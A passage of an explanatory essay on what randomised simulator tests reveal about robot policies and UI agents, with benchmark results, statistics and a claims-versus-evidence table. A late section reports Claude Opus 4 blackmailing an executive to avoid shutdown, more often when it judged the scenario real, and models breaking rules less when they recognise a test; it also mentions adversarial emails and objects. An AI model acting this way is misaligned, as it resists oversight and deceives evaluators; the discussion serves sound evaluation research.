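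A model's overall score also depends on how the results are averaged. Ma and colleagues run each variant once and average over all the variants, so kinds of change with more variants count for more. The benchmark contains 1,599 camera variants and 1,076 background variants. OpenVLA-OFT scores 69.6% by this method, but would score 71.4% if the seven kinds of change had equal weight.

### Faults in the robot's hardware

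*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether visual practice also helps when something is wrong with the robot itself. It kept every LIBERO task the same and introduced 11 faults, each at five levels of severity. Some faults change what the cameras show, such as a knocked camera or a robot bolted down in the wrong place, while others do not, such as commands that come out too strong or too weak.

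Cui and colleagues tested nine models over 881,500 episodes. Eight of the models ran all four suites, and their combined success rate fell from 93.2% without faults to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the five levels of fault severity. At the mildest level, the fixed camera turns by 2° or a command is off by 5%. At the most severe, these figures are 25° and 50%. They also verified that every condition was solvable, either by a controller that knew about the fault or by at least one of the models.

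One of the nine, OFT-Plus, is the model that Fei and colleagues had trained on altered scenes. Comparing it with the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT shows which faults that training helped with. The figures are average success rates, in per cent, over the five levels:

| Fault | Changes the picture? | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera turned | Yes | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Fixed camera moved | Yes | 59.0 | 78.7 |
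| Different lens on fixed camera | Yes | 87.4 | 92.2 |
| Wrist camera knocked out of place | Yes | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Robot's base moved | Yes | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| Table raised or lowered | Yes | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| Camera and arm misaligned in software | No | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| Commands too strong or too weak | No | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Commands sent at the wrong rate | No | 66.1 | 65.3 |

Cui and colleagues correctly conclude that visual training doesn't help with faults the camera can't see, but the results table supports a broader conclusion, that it doesn't help with every visible fault either. The training made little difference when the wrist camera was knocked, the base was moved or the table height was different, though all three change the picture. It helped only with changes to the fixed camera, including a change of lens, which makes objects look larger or smaller much as moving the camera does.

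Some of the differences between models come from the type of command they send. X-VLA sends the arm a destination, while many other models send a distance and direction to move from its current position. If the software is wrong about which way the arm is facing, each relative movement is off and the errors can accumulate. With a fixed destination, the robot can keep correcting the remaining error. X-VLA succeeded in 96.8% of episodes with this fault, compared with 97.6% without it, but in only 29.5% when the fixed camera moved, one of the lowest figures for any model.

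In a result similar to the one for reworded instructions, the combined success rate stayed at 93% when Cui and colleagues added random errors to the arm position that the robot's software reports to the policy. OpenVLA-OFT did as well as usual in the Spatial suite even when the reported position was entirely wrong, presumably because its cameras showed where the arm was. Ignoring the reported position did no harm here, but it could matter if something blocked the cameras. X-VLA does seem to use the reported position, since the false reports lowered its success rate by about five points. When errors of 2 cm went instead to the controller that moves the arm, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96% to 47%.

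### Different cameras and vaguer instructions

In RoboLab, Yang and colleagues tested policies trained only on recordings of real robots, so everything in the simulator was new to them. For the visual changes, they used two simple tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. Success rates are in per cent:

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving shadows | 100 | 90 | 0 |
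| Dim light | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Overexposure | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| New background | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| New table texture | 87.5 | 60 | 22.5 |
| External camera moved | 85 | 45 | 50 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60 | 25 | 10 |

They report that new backgrounds and table textures reduced success rates by less than 5%, and that the models were robust to lighting changes, with success rates of 90% to 100%. The lighting figures fit π0.5 well but not π0, which never succeeded with moving shadows or overexposure. The claim about textures is hard to check because these results include no success rate for the unaltered scene. The tests were also small, with ten episodes for each set of camera changes, so only the large differences deserve much confidence.

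All three models did worse when the wrist camera moved than when the external one did, but in *LIBERO-RIG* moving the fixed camera hurt performance most overall. The two studies moved their cameras by different amounts, and the models in *LIBERO-RIG* had learned from simulated demonstrations with a fixed camera in one place. π0.5 did worse with a moved wrist camera in both studies. In *LIBERO-RIG* it succeeded in 67.4% of episodes with a knocked wrist camera and 74.2% with a moved fixed one. π0 did worse with a moved fixed camera in *LIBERO-RIG*, where it succeeded in 57.5% of episodes, compared with 69.5% with a knocked wrist camera. Someone installing a robot would therefore need to test both cameras on the model they plan to use.

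The studies also differ on the effect of instructions. Across RoboLab's full set of 120 tasks, π0.5 succeeded 28.0% of the time with the default instructions and 15.3% with vague ones. A vague instruction gives the robot less information, so this drop isn't purely a failure of invariance, but it does show that the wording affected what π0.5 did. The tasks were new to π0.5, so it couldn't repeat a movement it had learned for each scene, as OpenVLA-OFT apparently did.

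### Six apps in eight versions

Ullrich and colleagues gave seven software agents fifteen simple tasks in the six OpenApps apps, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list or deleting an event. They tested the agents in over 10,000 runs on eight versions of the apps: the default, three with a different appearance and four with different content.

Most of the agents received a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. UI-TARS received only the screenshot. These are the average success rates for five of the agents, in per cent, when only the appearance changed:

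| Agent | Default | Dark theme | Black and white | Brush-lettering font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 | 69 | 77 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 81 | 82 | 84 |
| UI-TARS | 41 | 5 | 42 | 43 |
| Kimi-VL | 21 | 12 | 29 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The dark theme cut UI-TARS's success rate from 41% to 5%, although the black-and-white theme and the difficult font made no real difference. UI-TARS removed a saved place from the map in 93% of runs with the default theme and in none with the dark one. The dark colours alone can't explain the drop, because in the separate comparison of screen resolutions, UI-TARS succeeded 6% of the time with the dark theme at 1920 by 1080 pixels but 61% at 1280 by 720.

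The accessibility tree probably protected the other agents, as the wrist camera protected the robots, because a new colour theme needn't change the tree's text. Ullrich and colleagues ran GPT-4o with and without the tree on tasks that included opening apps and adding events. With the tree, it succeeded every time in every version. With only the screenshot, it succeeded in 11% of runs in both the default and the dark theme. The screenshot-only agent nearly always fails under both themes, so it passes a test that checks only whether its success rate differs between them.

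Content changes had more varied effects:

| Agent | Default | Long descriptions | Misleading descriptions | Adversarial text | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 | 78 | 75 | 75 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 82 | 79 | 81 | 79 |
| UI-TARS | 41 | 19 | 23 | 23 | 42 |
| Kimi-VL | 21 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 14 | 23 | 10 | 2 |

German text made Kimi-VL fail almost every task but left UI-TARS unaffected. Long descriptions halved UI-TARS's success rate, perhaps because they push buttons off the screen, which matters more to an agent that works from screenshots alone. The success rates of the two strongest agents hardly changed.

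The paper's best-known figure is that Kimi-VL's success rate ranges from 63% to 4% across versions of the apps, but this excludes tasks it never solved in any version. Over all fifteen tasks, the rate ranges from 29% to 2%. The figure also combines the two kinds of change, since the highest rate comes from the black-and-white theme and the lowest from German and adversarial text. When only appearance changes, the rate over all fifteen tasks ranges from 29% to 12%.

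Results for single tasks vary even more. Claude 4 Sonnet forwarded a message successfully in 20% of runs with the dark theme and 100% with long descriptions. But 10,000 runs divided among seven agents, eight versions and fifteen tasks leave only about a dozen for each combination, so chance could explain much of this variation. UI-TARS's sharp drop under the dark theme is far more convincing because it appears in the average over all tasks.

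Ullrich and colleagues found that for UI-TARS, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the standard deviation of outcomes across all versions of an app was often more than twice that within a single version. In those cases, roughly three-quarters or more of the variance came from differences between versions. Repeating the same task in a single version, as many benchmarks do, would have missed most of this variance.

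All these agents date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones should find such simple tasks easier, so the success rates are out of date. The experiments with and without the accessibility tree are more likely to remain useful, because they show that an agent's robustness depends on its inputs as well as its model.

### Loops, invalid actions and wrong apps

In the same tests, UI-TARS averaged 1.2 loops per run with the default theme and 2.2 with the dark one, so it often repeated itself when it failed. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged fewer than 0.2 loops per run in every version.

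Invalid actions are harder to interpret, because a low count is not always a good sign. UI-TARS made 2.12 per run in the default version, 2.60 with adversarial text and 0.71 with the dark theme, where it did worst. Its most common invalid actions included "finished()" and "wait()", which look like sensible commands in a format that the test didn't accept. It may have made fewer of them with the dark theme because it seldom got far enough to report that it had finished.

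Ullrich and colleagues count an agent as having misread the user's intent if it opens an app unrelated to the task. Qwen2.5-VL did this in 3% of runs in the default version, 36% with misleading descriptions and 45% with adversarial text. Yet its success rate rose from 8% by default to 23% with misleading descriptions and 10% with adversarial text, possibly because it became more likely to open apps of any kind. When the task was to go to a particular page, it succeeded in 6% of runs by default and in all runs with misleading descriptions. The measure of misread intent excludes this task, so it counts the extra activity only as errors.

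Kimi-VL showed the opposite pattern. Misleading descriptions reduced its rate of misread intent from 25% to 1%, but its success rate also fell, from 21% to 7%. The model may have opened fewer apps of any kind, so the rate of misread intent, like a count of violations, means little without the success rate.

### How little the tests measure safety

Across these studies, a model's good score in one setting was a poor guide to its score in another, and the size of the drop depended as much on the model as on the change. New backgrounds lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by five points and the original OpenVLA's by 51. The dark theme severely reduced UI-TARS's performance but did not affect GPT-4o's. General claims that robots tolerate new textures, or that agents struggle with dark themes, would therefore be wrong for some of the models tested.

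These tests offer much less evidence about safety. The main results of *LIBERO-Plus* and *LIBERO-RIG* are success rates, so an arm that stops short of a cup counts the same as one that knocks it off the table. Fei and colleagues include pictures of an arm hitting an object they had added to the scene, but don't count such collisions. RoboLab records collisions and wrong grasps automatically, but Yang and colleagues summarise the effects of lighting, textures and camera positions as success rates and completion times. Ullrich and colleagues measure more of the agent's behaviour than the others, but opening the wrong app usually wastes time without doing harm.

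The swapped instructions come closest to a test of safe behaviour. A robot that picks up the soup when told to pick up the butter might also pick up a hot pan after being told to leave it alone. None of these four studies tested an instruction to leave something alone. Doing so would take little extra work, since the simulators already calculate every contact between objects and OpenApps records the full state of its apps. A tester could put a glass beside the target in every variant, tell the robot not to touch the glass, and report how often it touched the glass under each kind of change.

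## Judging what a pass says about behaviour outside the simulator

A pass is stronger evidence of robustness when a fragile agent would have been less likely to pass. If every agent passes, the test can't separate robust agents from fragile ones, however many variants it contains.

Suppose an agent passes if it fails in none of n independent variants. As in the calculation for zero violations, a fragile agent that fails in a fraction f of all possible variants then passes with probability

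P(pass | fragile) = (1 − f)ⁿ

An agent that fails in 5% of cases has about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of passing all 60 variants, while one that fails in 0.1% of cases has about a 94% chance (0.999⁶⁰).

Bayes' rule shows how far a pass should change the tester's mind:

odds of robustness after = odds before × P(pass | robust) / P(pass | fragile)

If a robust agent never fails, the numerator is 1. A pass then multiplies the odds of robustness by about 22 when the alternative is an agent that fails 5% of the time, but by only 1.06 when the alternative fails 0.1% of the time. A tester who starts from even odds would end up 96% sure of robustness in the first case and 52% sure in the second, where the pass provides almost no evidence.

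In practice the tester doesn't know how often a fragile agent would fail. Suppose that before the test there is a 50% chance that the agent is robust, a 25% chance that it fails 5% of the time and a 25% chance that it fails 0.1% of the time. After a pass, the chances are about 67%, 2% and 32%. The pass nearly rules out frequent failures but is almost no evidence against rare ones. Rare failures still matter, because a robot that does 1,000 jobs a day and fails in 0.1% of them fails about once a day. Detecting that failure rate reliably would take roughly 3,000 runs, the number required by the bound for zero failures.

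All of this uses f, the failure rate in the test, which can be much lower than the rate in ordinary use. If a robot fails only in kitchens outside the tested range, f is zero and the robot always passes.

### Ranges that match the place of use

Let c be the share of real situations that fall inside the tested range, and let f_in and f_out be the failure rates inside and outside it. The failure rate in use is

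f_use = c × f_in + (1 − c) × f_out

Suppose the range covers 95% of real kitchens and the robot never fails in them. If it fails half the time in the other 5%, its failure rate in use is 2.5%, and no number of extra runs inside the range would reveal this.

The newsletter Understanding Robots collects examples of conditions that robot companies had not accounted for. Fauna Robotics had a robot that could walk on almost every surface until it met a very high-friction, textured carpet. Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation that assumed people would always go to the nearest robot. In practice they didn't, which had a large effect on how well the company's algorithms worked. Testing a wider range of floors would have revealed the carpet problem, but widening a range would not have revealed the warehouse problem, because the simulation treated people's habits as fixed.

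Tolerance of visual changes is also a poor guide to how an agent copes with anything else. Wang and colleagues tested their humanoid policies on familiar tasks with and without visual randomisation, and then on new tasks. These are the success rates, in per cent, of two of the policies on tasks that need a single skill, such as picking something up:

| Test | π0.5 | XR-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, usual appearance | 84.4 | 85.2 |
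| Familiar tasks, Low randomisation | 83.5 | 90.0 |
| Familiar tasks, Mid randomisation | 81.7 | 85.4 |
| Familiar tasks, High randomisation | 78.8 | 70.5 |
| New tasks in familiar rooms | 12.6 | 23.7 |
| New tasks in new rooms | 1.7 | 0.0 |

π0.5 lost less than six points under the strongest visual changes, so a tester who stopped there might have called it robust. It then failed at nearly nine in ten of the new tasks. A new task calls for new behaviour, so this isn't a failure of invariance, but someone about to put the robot in a house needs to know about it. The last row rests on only six tasks, and it changes the room and the task together, so it can't show how much harm a new room does by itself.

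Wide variation in one factor doesn't make up for missing variation in another. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to open doors. On doors with pull handles, the policy succeeded 5.0% of the time when trained with no visual randomisation, 55.8% when textures varied fully but the surrounding light didn't, and 80.8% when both varied. These results concern variation in training, but the same limit applies to tests. If the light in the test had never changed, the policy trained without varied light might have looked as good as the one trained with it.

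To estimate c, the tester can photograph and measure a random sample of the places where the agent will work, without using that sample to set the ranges. If 190 of 200 kitchens lie inside the ranges, coverage is about 95% for the factors that the tester measured, but it remains unknown for factors that nobody thought to measure.

### Agents that have practised on the test

NVIDIA points out that developers usually train and test robot policies on images from the same visual source. When a developer fine-tunes and tests a model in the same simulator, a high score gives little reason to expect success anywhere else. Calling the result pure memorisation of the set-up is a little too strong, since a model that copes with new starting positions has learned more than a fixed list of movements.

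Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, found good evidence that a policy's success in simulation can reveal little about how well it works on real robots. They fine-tuned several robot policies on the 90 simulated tasks of one LIBERO collection and ran each policy 50 times on every task. Nearly all the policies succeeded 90% to 95% of the time, but on real robots the same policies ranged from poor to good.

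Holding variants back from training reduces the overlap between training and test conditions, and testing in a different simulator or a real room reduces it further. Xue and colleagues tested their robot on held-back textures in simulation and on real doors it had never seen. It succeeded on the real doors 83% of the time, compared with 80% for an expert operating the same robot by remote control.

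Developers can also tune an agent to a test without training on it. Suppose a team makes 20 versions of a fragile agent, each of which fails in 5% of variants, and runs each version on 60 fresh draws. The chance that at least one version passes is

1 − (1 − 0.046)²⁰ ≈ 61%

If a team tests several versions of an agent and publishes only the result of the one that passed, that pass is almost no evidence of how the agent will behave outside the simulator. Readers therefore need to know how many versions the team tried. It is safer for someone outside the team to hold back a set of simulator variants and use it once, to test the final version.

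Understanding Robots describes a more visible result of narrow preparation. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot beat the human world record for 100 metres. The robots in the race didn't slow down after the finish as a runner would. They ran into a barrier, and one caught fire.

### Agreement between simulator and reality

A pass in a simulator is stronger evidence of behaviour outside it if that simulator has predicted real results before. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should establish this with paired measurements, because a simulator that looks realistic may still predict badly.

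Jain and colleagues filmed six real scenes, rebuilt each one in a simulator, and ran each policy 20 times in the real scene and 50 times in the copy. The usual way to compare the two sets of scores is Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when the simulated scores rise in a perfect straight line with the real ones and 0 when there is no linear relation. Over the six scenes, r averaged 0.9, and its lowest value was 0.81.

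These figures are high, but the paper describes only four policies. With four points, two unrelated sets of scores would give a correlation of 0.81 or more about one time in ten, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Agreement in all six scenes is much harder to attribute to chance, although the scenes aren't fully independent because the same policies appear in each.

The agreement also depended on briefly training each policy, before the simulated runs, on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. Jain and colleagues think that slight differences in lighting and missing shadows, which a person would barely notice, had disrupted the policies. The extra training is reasonable for comparing policies in general, but it is awkward for a safety test because the network that passes has had training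 that the original network lacked.

Correlation can mislead in other ways. As *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* notes, it becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. Many studies therefore add a measure of wrong rankings, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, the researchers find all the policies that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and take the largest real difference in score among them. They then average these differences over all the policies. With Rᵢ as the real score of policy i, Sᵢ as its simulated score and N as the number of policies,

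MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if S and R put i and j in different orders, otherwise 0]

A value of zero means that the simulator never reverses the order of two policies. The penalty for a reversal grows with the difference in performance between the two policies.

Small reversals may also be noise. Wang and colleagues tested three policies on three tasks, with 20 simulated and 10 real runs each, and found the same average ranking in both settings. Two policies changed places on one task, carrying a cup from a shelf to a desk. But they had succeeded 16 and 17 times out of 20 in simulation, and 6 and 5 times out of 10 in reality, so one different result in either setting would have removed the reversal. Wang and colleagues also trained the simulated and real versions of each policy separately, so they were comparing training methods more than identical networks.

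#### Rankings and failure rates

Even a perfect ranking leaves the actual failure rate unknown. Correlation stays the same if every simulated score shifts by a fixed amount or shrinks by a fixed factor. Suppose three robots put cups on a hot ring in 10%, 20% and 30% of relevant real-world runs, but in only 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of simulated ones. The correlation is exactly 1, yet the worst robot would complete 60 simulated variants without a violation about 84% of the time.

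Published simulators can underestimate or overestimate real-world success. *DREAM* (2026) tested the same three policies on two tasks, both on a real robot and in a simulated reconstruction of its workspace. Simulated and real success rates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 and ranked the policies identically, but the simulated rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) uses a neural network to predict what the robot will see next instead of calculating the physics. Policies scored slightly higher in this simulator than in reality, which is the more dangerous error for anyone relying on a pass.

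The error can also vary from task to task. Zhang and colleagues ran versions of π0.5 on ten tasks, with 30 real trials per task, and in simulated copies of the same scenes. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.887. On one task the model succeeded 50.0% of the time in reality and 73.3% in simulation, and on another it succeeded 23.3% of the time in reality and 13.3% in simulation. Each data point is the same kind of model on a different task, so the correlation shows that simulated success rates reflect how hard a task is, but not that they can be used to compare different models.

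Yang and colleagues, in their proposal for robot benchmarks, suggest estimating the chance that real success R exceeds some threshold θ, given the simulated result S:

p(R > θ | S) ∝ p(S | R > θ) × p(R > θ)

The measurements are left to later work, but invented figures can show how to do the calculation. Suppose half of all robots succeed more than 90% of the time in the real world. In past paired tests, 80% of those robots passed the simulated test, and so did 20% of the others. A robot that passes then has an 80% chance of being one that succeeds more than 90% of the time in the real world. The two pass rates have to come from real trials, so nobody can do this calculation with a simulator alone.

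#### Agreement about the effects of a change

For a test of invariance, the simulator needs to get both the success rate in ordinary conditions and the effect of a change right. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) checked this in *REALM* by comparing nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated episodes, using three vision-language-action models, seven tasks and five kinds of change to the appearance or the task. Task progress in simulation was strongly correlated with task progress in reality, both overall and for each kind of change, with p-values below 0.001.

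This is the most relevant evidence of its kind because it covers the changes themselves. But a small p-value shows only that the two sets of results are related, not that they are equal. If the 800 pairs were spread evenly over every combination of model, task and change, each combination would also have fewer than eight pairs, too few to tell us much about it.

Zhang and colleagues' real-world trials offer a rough check on the simulated results for LIBERO. After training on real demonstrations alone, π0.5 succeeded 32.7% of the time in the original setting, 26.3% under new lighting, 25.7% with a new table texture, 13.3% with a moved camera and 5.7% from a new starting pose. Moving the camera and changing the starting pose lowered success the most, as in Fei and colleagues' simulations. The robots, tasks and sizes of change differed, so only the order of the effects is comparable.

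Agreement between simulated and real results on one kind of task doesn't guarantee agreement on others. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated results had a correlation of 0.96 with those of 752 real trials of picking things up. There were fewer real trials of opening and closing things, and those estimates were less certain. Jain and colleagues add that simulators still handle soft objects and complicated contact poorly. A pass with rigid cups is therefore weak evidence of how a robot will behave when folding towels.

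All of these studies compare success or progress in simulation and in reality, but none compares how often a robot does something dangerous in each. Someone who wants to rely on how often a simulated robot puts cups on hot rings would have to check that rate separately, perhaps with a real hob that lights up but stays cold.

### Changes that someone chooses

Testing an agent on random variants estimates how often it fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. An attacker needs only one variant that defeats the agent, and can use that variant every time.

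If one variant in a million causes a failure, 60 random draws have about a 0.006% chance of including such a variant. The agent may fail just as rarely in ordinary use, but someone who knows that variant can make it fail every time. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Patch* that an object with an optimised appearance can defeat a robot policy that otherwise succeeds.

More random draws won't close this gap, because the harmful variant may be outside the simulator's range. A simulator that picks from 40 worktop textures will never produce a pattern designed to confuse a particular network. Active search helps more because it looks for failures, but it too can only vary the factors the tester chose.

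How well a pass predicts behaviour outside the simulator depends on who can alter what the agent sees. A robot in a private kitchen mostly faces accidental changes, such as bad light and unfamiliar mugs, and random variation is a sensible model of these. But anyone can write to a UI agent that reads emails from strangers, so a pass on random themes and fonts is no evidence of how it would respond to a message written to make it send money.

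### Agents that may recognise a test

Some agents might also pass because they behave better when they judge that a situation is artificial. The evidence comes from language models. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of an invented company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the scenario was a test. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded that the scenario was a test.

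This comparison doesn't prove that the judgement caused the difference, since something else in the model's reasoning could have led to both. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested for a causal link in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by altering the models' written reasoning. They found that covert rule-breaking became rarer when the reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more common when it didn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large panel of experts, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

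Suppose an agent judges a fraction q of test episodes to be artificial. Its violation rate is v_a in those episodes and v_r in the ones that it takes to be real. The tester measures

v = q × v_a + (1 − q) × v_r

If q were 90%, a figure invented for illustration, Claude Opus 4's two rates would give a measured rate of 11.4%, about a fifth of the rate in situations the model took to be real.

Comparing the variants with the reference setting won't reveal an agent that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. If the agent takes both for tests, it will behave equally well in both, and the tester will record perfect invariance.

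Odd-looking variants could make this worse. A calendar with brush-lettered text, a checkerboard background and appointments called "Event 1" and "Event 2" doesn't look like anyone's real calendar. An agent might therefore be more careful in the variants than in the reference setting, and the tester could mistake this for an effect of the font. This is a guess, because no published experiment appears to have varied how strange an interface looks and measured both the agent's suspicion and its behaviour. The opposite is also possible, since people do choose ugly themes, and a default app with three tidy appointments may look more like a test than a messy one.

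A tester can reduce the risk that the agent recognises the test by using themes that real apps offer, plausible names and a realistic amount of clutter. The tester can also check how often the agent's written reasoning mentions a test in each variant, and whether violations are rarer in those episodes. An agent may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a better check is to compare the test results with records of what the agent does in ordinary use.

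There is no comparable evidence for robot policies that turn images straight into movements. Jain and colleagues' policies did respond to the difference between simulated and real images, but the simplest explanation is that the simulated images were unfamiliar.

### What the tests are good for

Randomised tests are still worth running despite these limits, most clearly because they save time. According to Understanding Robots, a start-up called Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six real robots. At that rate, the 2,600 runs in the plan for the hob would take more than three weeks, with somebody resetting the cups after each one. A simulator can run many copies of the kitchen at once, and a robot's mistakes there can't burn anyone. According to Jain and colleagues, building a copy of a real scene now takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time and usually less than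 an hour altogether.

The tests are also better for refuting claims than for supporting them. If a developer claims that a robot never puts a cup on a hot ring, whatever the worktop looks like, one clear case with a valid white worktop disproves the claim, but no number of passes could prove it. If the claim is about rates, such as that the robot succeeds equally often with oak and white worktops, a single failure isn't enough to disprove it, because the robot might have failed with oak too.

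A failure can be informative even when the simulator is crude. Suppose a robot succeeds with a badly drawn oak worktop and repeatedly fails with an equally badly drawn white one. The cups, the ring and the physics are the same in both, and a person can do the task from either set of images. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on the worktop's colour, at least in images of this kind, and its developers can investigate why.

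It is less certain how far that failure predicts trouble in a real kitchen. The poor graphics may have put the robot near the limit of what it could recognise, so that a change it would handle in reality was enough to make it fail. The simulated scores in *DREAM* were mostly too low, which shows that simulators can be harder than reality. A few real trials with a white worktop would settle the question, and the tester can use the simulated failure to choose those trials.

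### Matching the claim to the evidence

A developer should claim no more than the evidence supports. In this table, each claim about the robot at the hob covers more than the one before it, and generally needs the earlier evidence as well:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It tolerates these textures | Matched runs with each texture in valid variants, and a difference from the reference setting that stays within a limit fixed in advance |
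| It tolerates textures of this kind | The same result with many textures that the developers never used for training or for choosing between versions |
| It tolerates ordinary changes of appearance in this simulator | Textures, light and camera varied separately and together, over ranges measured in real kitchens |
| It avoids hot rings whatever the kitchen looks like | Trials with hot and cold rings under each kind of change, with the usual clues to heat varied separately |
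| It puts a cup on a hot ring in less than 1% of simulated runs | At least 300 independent runs with a hot ring and no violations, or more runs if there are any |
| It does so in less than 1% of real runs | Paired real and simulated trials that measure this act, plus enough real trials to support the limit directly or to correct the simulated rate |
| It resists people who want it to fail | Attempts by skilled people who know how the robot works and may change anything that an attacker could change |
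| It behaves the same when nobody is testing it | Records from ordinary use, compared with the test results |
| It is safe in use | All of the above for every serious hazard, a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, safeguards that work when the robot fails, such as an emergency stop, and continued monitoring after it starts work |
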